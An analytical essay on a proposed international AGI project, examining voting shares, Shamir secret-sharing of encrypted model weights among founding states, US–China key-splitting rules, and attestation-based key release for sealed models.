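The United States might reach two-thirds of the vote on its own. Companies could buy equity but would get no votes for it. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and the organisation left their equity out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. The only real check on it would then be the second condition, the agreement of six founders, which the draft treaty text at the end of the plan omits.

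The encrypted weights follow a different rule from the votes. Each of the nine founders would hold a share, and any two-thirds of them could open the weights together. If the shares were equal, 28 of the 84 possible groups of six would exclude the United States. Any six of the other eight founders could therefore open a model by combining their shares, although the treaty would forbid this without an American vote.

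Forethought proposes dividing the weights to protect the other founders against the United States, which might seize the data centres once the project had created AGI. Half the data centres would be on American soil. For further protection, the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

### What the footnotes concede

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version, expresses more doubt in its footnotes than in its main text. The footnote on kill switches reads, "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this." It suggests that each founder could instead own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. If the United States broke the agreement, the other founders could then reduce the computing power available to it but could not stop the American chips.

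Neither version of the switch would protect the weights. If the United States took over a data centre where a model was running, it could copy the decrypted file in minutes and load it on other chips. The draft treaty has no provisions for kill switches or for dividing the weights, so negotiators would have to write both.

The author gives the United States a majority, assuming that it would not accept less, and lists threats that other countries could use to bring the United States in, such as withholding the machines needed to make chips. The author admits that many of these demands are far outside what is likely today, but argues that governments might behave very differently if they believed AGI was near. In another footnote, the author reports having become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough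 to make AI systems behave as intended.

These doubts mostly concern a project that builds AI. A government might refuse to let foreigners switch off its data centres but still let them hold a share of the key to a model it no longer uses.

### If the organisation only stored models

A split key would protect a stored model much better than one in daily use. An organisation that runs models every day has to keep decrypted weights in its data centres nearly all the time. If the American government seized those data centres, it would get the decrypted weights, and the split key would protect only the encrypted backups. In a vault for retained models, the files would stay encrypted for years, and the holders would combine their shares of the key only for an agreed opening.

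The vault would have no chips to switch off, so its nearest equivalent of a kill switch would be destroying key shares. If opening a model took six of nine shares, any four holders could make every encrypted copy permanently unreadable by destroying theirs, without sending anyone to the vault. Negotiators should realise that any group of holders able to block an opening could also destroy the model.

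A slow decision would do much less harm, since nobody would be waiting to use the model. The holders could therefore set a high threshold and a long notice period that would cripple a working laboratory.

The list of keyholders would also have to change. Forethought encourages China to join, but not as a founder, because it presumes that the United States would refuse. China could buy votes but would have no key share. That may suit a project meant to stay ahead of its competitors, but China would be unlikely to seal its own models under a system in which the United States and eight of its partners held all the keys.

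Finally, under the plan, members would share the profits, but a sealed model earns nothing. States would join a storage agreement mainly to keep their rivals' models sealed, so they would care more about who could open a model than about profit.

### How to split a key

The footnotes suggest a method from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) for splitting a secret among *n* holders so that any *t* of them can recover it.

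The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and *t* points determine a polynomial curve of degree *t* − 1. A computer treats the key as a number, *S*, and picks random numbers for the other coefficients:

q(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

The first holder receives q(1), the second q(2), and so on. Any *t* holders have enough points to reconstruct the curve, and its value at x = 0 is the key. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime larger than both the key and the number of holders.

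Suppose the key is 7, the prime is 11, and any two of three holders should be able to recover the key. This requires a straight line, so the computer picks one random number as the slope, say 3, which gives q(x) = 7 + 3x. The values at 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. The three shares are the remainders after dividing these values by 11, which are 10, 2 and 5.

If the second and third holders meet, they can see that the line rises by 3 between x = 2 and x = 3. The line has the value 2 at x = 2, so they go back two steps to x = 0 and get 2 − 6 = −4. This counts as 7 when the numbers wrap round at 11, so the key is 7. The first holder alone knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. A key of 0 would fit with a slope of 10, a key of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one line through that point, so the first holder has learned nothing about which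 key is right.

Real keys are much longer, but the procedure is the same. A share of a 256-bit key takes up about 32 bytes. Encrypting the model file and splitting only the key is easier than splitting the file directly, because each share of the file would be as large as the model.

### Six shares out of nine

For a threshold of six, the curve has degree five. Five colluding holders can draw exactly one such curve for every possible key, so their shares reveal nothing about the key. Cutting the key into six pieces would be far less safe, because five pieces would leave only about 43 bits unknown. A computer that tested a billion possibilities a second would find those bits in less than three hours.

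If three holders lose their shares, the other six can still open the model. A fourth loss makes the model permanently unreadable. Any four holders can also block an opening by refusing to take part, since only five shares would remain.

Shamir cites an older puzzle about a cabinet that opens only when at least six of eleven scientists are present. The cabinet would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. For six of nine states, the same calculation gives 126 locks and 56 keys per state. A vault door with padlocks could in principle enforce the rule, but the states would find short numbers much easier to manage than physical keys.

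The holders can also replace their shares without changing the key by switching to a new random curve with the same value at x = 0. In the small example, adding 4x to the line gives 7 + 7x and new shares of 3, 10 and 6. A spy who combined the first holder's old share, 10, with the second holder's new one, also 10, would calculate a key of 10 instead of 7. If the nine states changed their shares every year and destroyed the old ones, a spy would have to steal six shares within the same year.

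A threshold scheme can't make the holders independent of one another. Several of the nine founders have closely linked intelligence services, and the other eight all depend to some extent on the United States. The United States would need help from only five of them to open a model, and it might get that help through ordinary diplomatic pressure. Choosing holders with different alliances would probably add more security than raising the threshold from six to seven.

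Whoever creates the key could keep a full copy of it. If the developer created the key and kept a copy, it could still decrypt the weights if its government later took the encrypted file from the vault, even if the developer really did delete its own weights. The states should instead generate the key together on a machine they have all examined, each contributing random numbers, and then destroy the machine's storage.

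### Giving one state a veto

The United States might object that the other eight countries could open an American model without it. The simplest remedy would be to keep the only copy of the encrypted file in the United States, because six key shares are useless without it. But a fire could then destroy the model, and the other members would again depend on inspections of an American building.

Another remedy is to give the United States more shares, as in Shamir's example of a company whose president holds three. If the United States held four shares and the other eight states held one each, the treaty could set the threshold at nine of the twelve shares. The United States and any five others could then open the model, but the other eight, with only eight shares between them, could not open it without the United States. This matches the plan's voting rules much better, but the model would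 be lost if the United States lost or destroyed its shares.

### Dividing a key between the United States and China

A treaty between two rival countries could start by giving each country one key share and requiring both shares to open a model. This is the easiest rule to explain, and a model would stay sealed unless both governments agreed to open it.

The rule's weakness is that losing either share would destroy the model, and even experts lose keys. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which three trustees each had part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to count the votes. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts that one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part and the association had to void the election. It then switched to a rule that needs only two of the three parts, according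 to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). The association could hold another election, but nobody could lawfully replace a lost model under a training cap.

The United States and China could make the same switch by giving a third share to a neutral country, so that any two shares would open a model. The model could then still be opened if one share were lost. However, the neutral country could join the United States in opening a Chinese model, or join China in opening an American one. Both rivals would spend years trying to influence it, and each would suspect the other of having succeeded. The election's trustees were sensible to avoid deadlock, because an election has to produce a result. Deadlock over a sealed model would leave it sealed, whereas opening it could not be undone.

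Requiring shares from both the United States and China, and from at least one neutral country, would be safer. Suppose the two rivals held three shares each, three neutral countries held one each, and the treaty set the threshold at seven of the nine shares. The two rivals together would have six and would need a neutral country. One rival and all three neutral countries would also have only six, so neither rival could be left out.

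Requiring a neutral state's share would protect other countries from a private deal between Washington and Beijing. It would also make theft harder. If only the two rivals' shares were needed, each would have to steal only the other's. Under this proposal, it would also have to obtain a neutral state's share.

The table compares the rules, assuming that each holder has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing everything it holds while the model is in storage.

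| Rule | Who can block an opening | If the United States and China disagree | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rivals | Either rival | The model stays sealed | 9.8% |
| Any two of the rivals and one neutral | Any two holders | The neutral can side with either | 0.7% |
| Both rivals and one of three neutrals | Either rival, or all three neutrals | The model stays sealed | 9.8% |
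| Any six of nine founders | Any four founders | China has no share | 0.06% |

If each rival kept a backup of its share in another safe, with the same 5 per cent risk of accidental loss, the chance of losing the key under the first rule would fall to about 0.5 per cent. A second safe would give spies another target, but most governments already know how to guard small secrets in several places. The holders should prove every year that they can still read their shares, perhaps by opening a harmless test file whose key they have split in the same way.

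Backups would not help against a government that destroyed its share on purpose. China and the United States could each permanently disable the other's models this way. Fear of retaliation should discourage both from doing so, but the country with the less valuable models would have less to lose.

Negotiators who feared endless deadlock could adopt Intelsat's idea of relaxing the rule after 60 days. The key shares could not enforce this, because the threshold is fixed when the computer creates the curve. A neutral country would have to hold extra shares and promise not to use them until the delay had passed. Both rivals would then have to trust that promise, and avoiding deadlock hardly seems worth that for a model that is safest when sealed.

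### Where the protection ends

These rules work only if no unencrypted copy survives from before the sealing, and they stop protecting the weights once the holders combine their shares and decrypt the model.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses model locking as a way to deal with the early copies. Special chips would encrypt the weights during training. Developers could still train and test a model, but they would need a key from an oversight body to use it outside approved machines. Locking would not prevent misuse on the developer's own approved machines. It would also come too late for retained models, which developers trained on ordinary chips.

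*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes encrypting the weights so that only certain chips could decrypt them for use. Inspectors would then also know where the model could run. The encryption would probably not survive a physical attack on the chips unless manufacturers hardened them considerably.

The other idea is to divide the model itself, with some of the weights in one data centre and the rest in another. A monitored centre might perform only one layer of the calculation, but the model could not answer without that layer. The United States and China could test a retained model this way without either having the whole file. The model would run slowly if the centres were far apart, and a country with all the layers but one might be able to train a replacement.

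### Checking the machine before releasing the key

Companies already have a related problem when customers want to run a developer's model on their own computers. They try to solve it with confidential computing, in which a processor keeps a program's memory encrypted so that the computer's owner cannot read it. The developer's system releases the key that decrypts the model only after the hardware provides evidence of what it is running, a step called attestation.

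Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released as a developer preview. The model's developer first signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet. The machine then requests a single-use random challenge from a key broker program. Its processors sign a reply containing the challenge, a measurement of the running software, and a temporary key for receiving the model's key. The broker checks that the signatures are valid and recent and that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them. If the machine passes these checks and meets the conditions, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only the measured software can read it.

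A similar process in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* also rejects machines with unexpected firmware or disabled security features. The single-use challenge stops an attacker from recording a valid reply and reusing it.

Nine states could adapt this by each running a broker. Every broker would check the machine separately and send its share of the key, and the machine would combine the shares in protected memory. No official would see the whole key. A government could also set conditions in advance, such as allowing the software to answer a set of safety questions but not to save the weights to a disk.

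The preview's tests are only weak evidence that this would work. The public suite's 91 checks test the protocol's logic with made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips. The introductory demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process with a placeholder key. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but this is the vendor's own account, and no attacker was trying to break in.

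A signature can also be valid even if an attacker has extracted the signing key from a chip. Help Net Security reports that researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential-computing hardware, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes from its system's protections physical attacks, a corrupt administrator of the key-release service, and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. A state hosting a vault could attempt all of these, because it has laboratories, time and the machine on its territory.

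Better hardware for storing weights may come, but a treaty signed soon could not rely on it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security most needs, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth in importance. They describe the module as something for engineers to design and build.

China would also object that Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American companies. The broker accepts a machine because its certificates trace back to the manufacturer, and the US government might order a manufacturer to certify a machine that did not meet the conditions. Chinese officials would probably want to examine the hardware themselves and keep inspectors beside it whenever the holders combined their shares. American officials would want the same if a Chinese manufacturer supplied the machine.
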